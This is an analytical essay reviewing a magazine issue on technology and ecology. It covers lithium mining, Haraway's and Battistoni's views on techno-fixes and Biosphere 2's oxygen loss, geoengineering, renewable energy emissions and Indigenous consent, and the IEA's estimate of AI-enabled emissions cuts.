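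The ratio shrinks when the rock is included. Copper ore is often about 0.6 percent copper, so the 50 kilograms or so in an electric car require more than 8 tonnes of ore, and nickel adds more. But coal miners move a lot of waste rock too. Joey Nijnens and colleagues included waste rock in a 2023 study in the journal *Joule* and concluded that the energy transition would require substantially less mining than the fossil fuel system does now. Recyclers can also recover copper and lithium from an old electric car, but they can't recover burned gasoline.

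So the objection works against anyone who would rather keep using oil than mine lithium, but it has little force against Riofrancos, who compares one zero-emission future with another. A world total also doesn't show where the damage occurs, and closing a coal mine in Wyoming doesn't give the people of Toconao more water.

### Most lithium goes into cars

For the most part, lithium has little to do with computers, as a reader of a technology magazine might object. A 60 kilowatt-hour car battery stores as much energy as about 1,000 laptop batteries. If the world buys 1.2 billion phones and 200 million laptops a year, their batteries total about 30 gigawatt-hours. The IEA put demand for electric vehicle batteries at about 950 gigawatt-hours in 2024, more than 30 times as much.

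Backup batteries in data centers do little to change this. Five minutes of backup for a 100-megawatt data center takes about 8 megawatt-hours of battery capacity, as much as roughly 140 electric cars. Four hours of storage, which would help the same site run on solar power into the evening, would take as much as about 6,700 cars.

Lithium is therefore a poor basis for criticizing the computer industry's direct footprint. Cobalt would be a better one, since phones and other portable electronics used more than a quarter of the world's supply in 2022. Weigel follows cobalt from Congo in her introduction to the Haraway interview. Haraway feels conflicted about large solar and wind farms because of the mining they require. In an earlier issue of Logic, Miriam Posner wrote that the software that companies use to manage supply chains gives them little information about conditions at their suppliers.

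Still, the electric car was a reasonable subject for the issue, because Tesla was based in Palo Alto in 2019 and its cars were Silicon Valley's best-known answer to climate change. Riofrancos examined the downsides of that answer, which replaced the engine but left Americans as dependent on driving as before.

### Lithium since 2019

Electric cars made up more than one in five new cars sold worldwide in 2025, according to Beltran's *How to Think About the Extractive Problem of Lithium Mining* (2026). The IEA's 2025 minerals outlook reported that lithium demand rose by nearly 30 percent in 2024, to around 200,000 tonnes, and projected that it would reach about five times that level by 2040 under governments' stated policies. Supply grew even faster for a while, and the price fell by more than 80 percent from its peak.

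*Extraction* also covers lithium mining in new places, including Portugal and Nevada, where a group called the People of Red Mountain opposes a mine on land sacred to Indigenous people. These cases complicate the older idea of extractivism. Nevada's lithium may well end up in American cars, so it would not meet Gudynas's criterion that the resource be exported, but the local objections are much the same as in Chile.

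*Extraction* (Umberger and Tapiawala, 2026), a review for an association of energy lawyers, compares the book to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 attack on pesticides. The comparison is flattering but imperfect, because lithium, unlike pesticides, is also part of the remedy for a larger harm. The reviewer for The Nation (2026) focuses on the author's proposal to give more people a say in how the world uses its minerals, and notes that she admits this would be difficult.

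In 2022 Chile's Supreme Court suspended new lithium licenses because they named no specific sites, which made it impossible to consult Indigenous communities in time. Two years later SQM agreed to put its Atacama lithium business into a joint venture with Codelco, the state copper company, which would own just over half. The Chilean public should get more of the profit, but the agreement also provides for lithium production on the salt flat until 2060.

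## Can technology repair ecological damage, according to the issue?

Donna Haraway and Alyssa Battistoni give a qualified yes. Haraway welcomes technology that people develop for the places they live in, but rejects the "techno-fix," a technical remedy that leaves the social and political causes of a problem in place. Battistoni expects that people will need machines to keep damaged ecosystems working. She bases her argument on Biosphere 2, where eight people struggled to keep ecosystems working even with a great deal of machinery.

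### Haraway and the "god trick"

Haraway told Logic that she is "very pro-technology," but she criticizes techno-fixes because their designers depend on huge amounts of capital and have little to do with the communities that must live with the results. Those communities may need something else, such as re-engineered water systems or different kinds of mortgages. For example, a family whose house floods every few years might gain more from a loan that let them move than from a better pump.

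Her sharpest criticism is of Stewart Brand, who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a countercultural guide to tools and ideas, in 1968 and later became influential in Silicon Valley. She says that people like him perform the "god trick," her name for claiming to see the world objectively from nowhere in particular. The charge fits Brand well. In 1966 he campaigned for NASA to release a photograph of the whole Earth, a view too distant to show who owns the land, and he later put one on the catalog's cover.

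She also thinks that Brand's circle cannot mourn, and that they want to fix whatever is broken rather than accept that some losses are permanent. Her example is "resurrection biology," the attempt to bring back extinct species, which Brand promotes through Revive & Restore, a nonprofit he co-founded.

Later events partly support Haraway's view. In 2025 the company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, but the animals were gray wolves with 20 edits to their DNA, as its chief scientist later acknowledged. But Revive & Restore helped the US Fish and Wildlife Service clone a black-footed ferret in 2020 from cells frozen in 1988. All other living black-footed ferrets descended from seven animals, so the clone's genes were valuable. A second clone gave birth in 2024. The project seems to meet Haraway's standard, since it served a breeding program that biologists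 had run for decades.

### Who caused the Anthropocene?

"Anthropocene" is a proposed name for a geological epoch defined by human influence. Haraway grants that the word has brought scientists, artists and activists together, but objects that it presents the damage as the act of a species, as if humans would ruin any planet they lived on. She blames a particular economic history of about five hundred years, from the plantation to industrial capitalism. The distinction matters in practice because people can change an economy.

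Even "climate change" seems too narrow a term to Haraway in some places. A scientist from the south who goes to the Arctic to study sea ice with Indigenous people will find the Inuktitut word *sila* translated as "weather," although it means much more. She thinks the scientist will struggle to collaborate without also learning to use the local categories.

Emissions data support her on the Anthropocene. The economist Lucas Chancel estimated that the richest tenth of the world's people caused 48 percent of emissions in 2019, and the poorest half 12 percent. Extinctions fit her account less well. Hunters in New Zealand wiped out the moa, a giant flightless bird, by about 1450, before Europeans had planted crops in the Pacific. Her history explains the scale of the present damage better than why humans do damage at all. In 2024 geologists voted down a proposal to make the Anthropocene an official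 epoch, but many of them objected mainly to its starting date in the 1950s, because humans had already been influencing the planet for thousands of years.

### Why Biosphere 2 ran short of oxygen

Eight crew members sealed themselves into Biosphere 2 in 1991. Grist reports that a Texas millionaire had paid for the three-acre structure, which cost $150 million. Nelson (2018), one of the eight, writes that its purposes included creating a new kind of ecological laboratory and learning how to support people on long space missions.

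Over the first 16 months, the oxygen level inside fell from the normal 20.9 percent to about 14.2 percent, an average loss of about 140 parts per million a day. The crew developed altitude sickness because the air had become like that at 15,000 feet, according to the Environmental Law Institute.

At first nobody could explain the loss. Soil microbes take in oxygen and give off carbon dioxide, so the missing oxygen should have turned up as carbon dioxide. If all of it had, the air would have been nearly 7 percent carbon dioxide, enough to knock people out, but the actual level was a small fraction of that. The habitat had a machine for removing carbon dioxide, but a crew member wrote from inside, in *Biosphere 2 Oxygen and other Questions* (1993), that the machine accounted for only about a fifth of the missing oxygen.

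Concrete turned out to be responsible for much of the rest. Hawkins (2023), who was building a computer simulation of the habitat, takes the explanation from a research paper of January 1994. Microbes in the soil were consuming more oxygen than the designers had expected. The carbon dioxide they gave off then reacted with calcium hydroxide in the exposed concrete:

Ca(OH)₂ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + H₂O

Plants would normally take up carbon dioxide and release oxygen. Here much of the carbon dioxide ended up in the concrete as calcium carbonate, where they could not reach it. In January 1993 the managers began pumping in oxygen from outside.

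E-flux's summary of Battistoni's essay calls Biosphere 2 "a spectacular failure." That is fair if its purpose was to keep people alive without help, but less so if it was a laboratory. The building leaked less than 10 percent of its air a year, which made the slow fall in oxygen detectable. A greenhouse losing oxygen at the same rate, but exchanging a tenth of its air with the outside every day, would have settled only about 0.14 percentage points below the normal oxygen level. Scientists still use the building. Scientific American's *Biosphere 2* describes researchers switching off the sprinklers to see how its miniature ecosystems respond, and a manager told Michigan Public (2025) that its rainforest is among the most heavily instrumented in the world.

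### What it costs to replace nature

Battistoni concludes that people can replace some of what ecosystems do, but only crudely and at great expense. She cites the biologist John Avise, who calculated that the life support Earth provides to the current generation would cost three quintillion dollars at Biosphere 2's prices.

The sum is easy to reconstruct. Dividing $150 million by eight people and two years gives about $9.4 million per person per year. Multiplying that by the 5.5 billion people then alive and by 60 years gives roughly $3.1 quintillion. The result is as much a joke as an estimate, because it spreads the whole cost of a prototype over only its first two years. But Avise's argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. In the 1990s New York City agreed to spend well over $1 billion protecting the forests and farmland that clean its drinking water, because a filtration plant would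 have cost several times as much.

Her other example is Hanyuan County in China, where pesticides have killed many of the bees and workers pollinate pear trees by hand with feather dusters. They have the job only because their labor costs less than renting beehives. Battistoni infers that private companies will rarely pay to replace nature's work and that someone else will have to, though she doesn't settle who.

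### Drones and starfish robots

Battistoni names two tools that already help. Drones drop seeds on damaged land, doing some of the work of birds, and a robot on the Great Barrier Reef kills crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral. She adds that a drone cannot lay eggs and a robot cannot grow new coral.

Companies have since made large promises about the drones. Renew's *The wild world of robofauna and regenerative robots* reports that AirSeed's drones can drop 250,000 seed pods a day, and that Flash Forest aims to plant a billion trees by 2028. Neither figure measures how many trees survive. Animals eat many of the dropped seeds, and others dry out before they take root. If 1 percent of AirSeed's pods became trees, a day's drop would produce 2,500, not many more than the number of seedlings an experienced planter can plant by hand in a day. Jorge Castro and colleagues make this objection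 in the title of a 2023 paper, *Forest restoration is more than firing seeds from a drone*. Drones are most useful where people can't safely go, such as steep slopes after a fire.

Killing starfish does help coral, but the best evidence comes from human divers, who inject the starfish one at a time. Samuel Matthews and colleagues reported in 2024 that coral cover grew by as much as 44 percent in areas where divers had killed enough starfish early enough. Robots could search for longer and in rougher water than people can.

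The starfish are native to the reef, which Battistoni's short description doesn't make clear. They become a problem when their numbers grow rapidly, and many scientists think that fertilizer washing off farms contributes by feeding the algae that starfish larvae eat. A robot that kills starfish while the farms keep releasing fertilizer looks very much like a techno-fix. It may still be worth having, since the coral could die long before anyone changes how Queensland grows sugarcane.

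### Where they agree, and the case of geoengineering

Battistoni quotes Haraway's line "There is no Eden under glass," and the two share its premise that people can neither restore an untouched nature nor build a replacement for it. Both also oppose schemes to manage the whole atmosphere. Battistoni associates these schemes with the ecomodernists, who look to advanced technology to reduce humanity's demands on nature. Brand co-wrote their 2015 manifesto.

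Haraway and Battistoni differ mainly over money and over what makes a tool acceptable. Haraway worries that investors will fund the wrong machines, while Battistoni worries that nobody will pay for the useful ones. Both could easily happen, because a company can patent a drone but can't charge anyone for a healthy forest. Battistoni judges a tool largely by whether it can do some of an ecosystem's work. Haraway would first want to know whether the people who live there had any part in designing it, so the same seeding drone could meet her test in one valley but not in another.

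Solar geoengineering is the clearest example of what both reject. Its supporters want to reflect more sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, notes that the idea dates from the 1960s and that research has been limited to computer models. The particles would cool the planet, but carbon dioxide would continue to build up and acidify the oceans. If the spraying stopped suddenly, much of the suppressed warming would arrive within a decade or two.

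In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to test a balloon over northern Sweden, without releasing any particles on that flight. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people of the region, objected that nobody had consulted them, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024. The following year Stardust, a private company, raised $60 million to develop reflective particles, which is close to the arrangement Haraway feared. Supporters of research argue, reasonably, that if universities can't run small public experiments, a government that turns to geoengineering in desperation will know less about the risks and may have to buy what it needs from a company like Stardust.

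### Are solar and wind farms "only maybe" better?

Because of her doubts about mining, Haraway says that large solar and wind farms may be better than fracking in Monterey County, California, "but only maybe." She adds that nobody is yet doing a full supply-chain analysis.

For greenhouse gases, researchers had been doing one for years. A life-cycle assessment adds up the emissions from mining, manufacturing, construction, operation and disposal, then divides the total by the electricity that a plant generates in its lifetime. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published these figures in 2014, in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour:

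| Source | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 740 | 820 | 910 |
| Gas (combined cycle) | 410 | 490 | 650 |
| Large solar farms | 18 | 48 | 180 |
| Hydropower | 1 | 24 | 2,200 |
| Nuclear | 4 | 12 | 110 |
| Onshore wind | 7 | 11 | 56 |

Even the worst solar farm in the set emitted less than half as much as the best gas plant. Monterey County mostly produces oil, so cars are a better comparison there. A 25-mile-per-gallon gasoline car emits about 356 grams of carbon dioxide a mile from its tailpipe. An electric car that uses 0.3 kilowatt-hours a mile from a typical solar farm causes about 14 grams. If making its battery emits five tonnes and the car lasts 180,000 miles, the battery adds another 28 grams a mile. Haraway's "only maybe" was therefore already wrong about climate when she said it.

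She was also partly wrong about rare earths. Many wind turbines use them in their magnets, but most solar panels don't contain them. She was right to ask about the working conditions of the people who make the equipment, which a panel's carbon figure doesn't measure. In 2021 researchers at Sheffield Hallam University reported that the Xinjiang region of China made about 45 percent of the world's solar-grade polysilicon, and linked its producers to forced labor by Uyghurs.

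### Land and consent

Solar power's ecological effects also depend on where it is built, which the carbon figures don't measure. Haraway objects to "giant land grabs in the desert," and the Ivanpah solar plant in California's Mojave Desert, which opened in 2014, illustrates the problem. It covers about 3,500 acres of desert tortoise habitat, and the concentrated sunlight from its mirrors has killed birds in flight. Ordinary panels don't concentrate sunlight, and they can go on roofs, where the median emissions are about 41 grams per kilowatt-hour, slightly lower than for large solar farms. However, rooftop power costs considerably more, and many cities lack enough roof space to meet their needs.

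The historian Nick Estes, a citizen of the Lower Brule Sioux Tribe, raises the question of consent in another interview in the issue, *Water Is Life* (2019). He recalls telling a friend that Indigenous people weren't protesting against wind turbines and solar panels on their land. The friend answered, "Yet." For Estes, what matters with any technology is who has the power to decide how to use it.

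Estes's main example is the Pick-Sloan Plan, under which the US Army built dams on the Missouri River and seized 550 square miles of Native land between 1946 and 1966. The dams flooded seven reservations and forced thousands of people to move. In the table, the dams' electricity would look very clean. Estes prefers wind and solar partly because they don't need the same central control, since a grid can lose a few turbines without a disaster. But he expects energy companies to try to centralize them. His program, the Red Deal, ties clean energy to the return of land.

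His friend's "yet" came true in Norway in 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled that the permits for two wind farms on the Fosen peninsula violated the rights of Sámi reindeer herders. The turbines kept running, and the herders eventually accepted settlements. A Norwegian official could reasonably argue that wind farms have to be built somewhere because a warming Arctic also threatens the reindeer, but that doesn't justify building them on a particular pasture without the herders' agreement.

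### The case for large-scale technology

Solar panels are the strongest argument against Haraway's preference for local technology. Factories, most of them in China, mass-produce identical panels for places their designers will never see. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that the cost of electricity from new large solar farms fell by about 85 percent between 2010 and 2020. Concentrated capital and detachment from place, both of which she dislikes about techno-fixes, did a lot to make the panels cheap enough for small communities to buy.

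The International Energy Agency has made a similarly hopeful case for AI. In *Energy and AI* (2025), it estimated that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, about 5 percent of the energy-related total. These applications help factories, buildings and vehicles use less energy. The agency expected emissions from data centers' electricity use to be about 300 million tonnes that year, or 500 million if AI grew especially fast. If savings rise in proportion to adoption, about a fifth of the assumed adoption would offset the lower figure, and a little over a third would offset the higher one.

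The estimate of 1.4 billion tonnes could be too low, since it leaves out any scientific breakthroughs that AI might bring, such as better battery materials. But it assumes that companies and governments remove obstacles to adoption, including poor access to data and a shortage of skills, and the agency saw no momentum toward doing so. The savings may also lead people to do more of the same activity, as when smoother traffic encourages more driving. The estimate does not subtract the emissions from any extra oil that producers extract with similar software.
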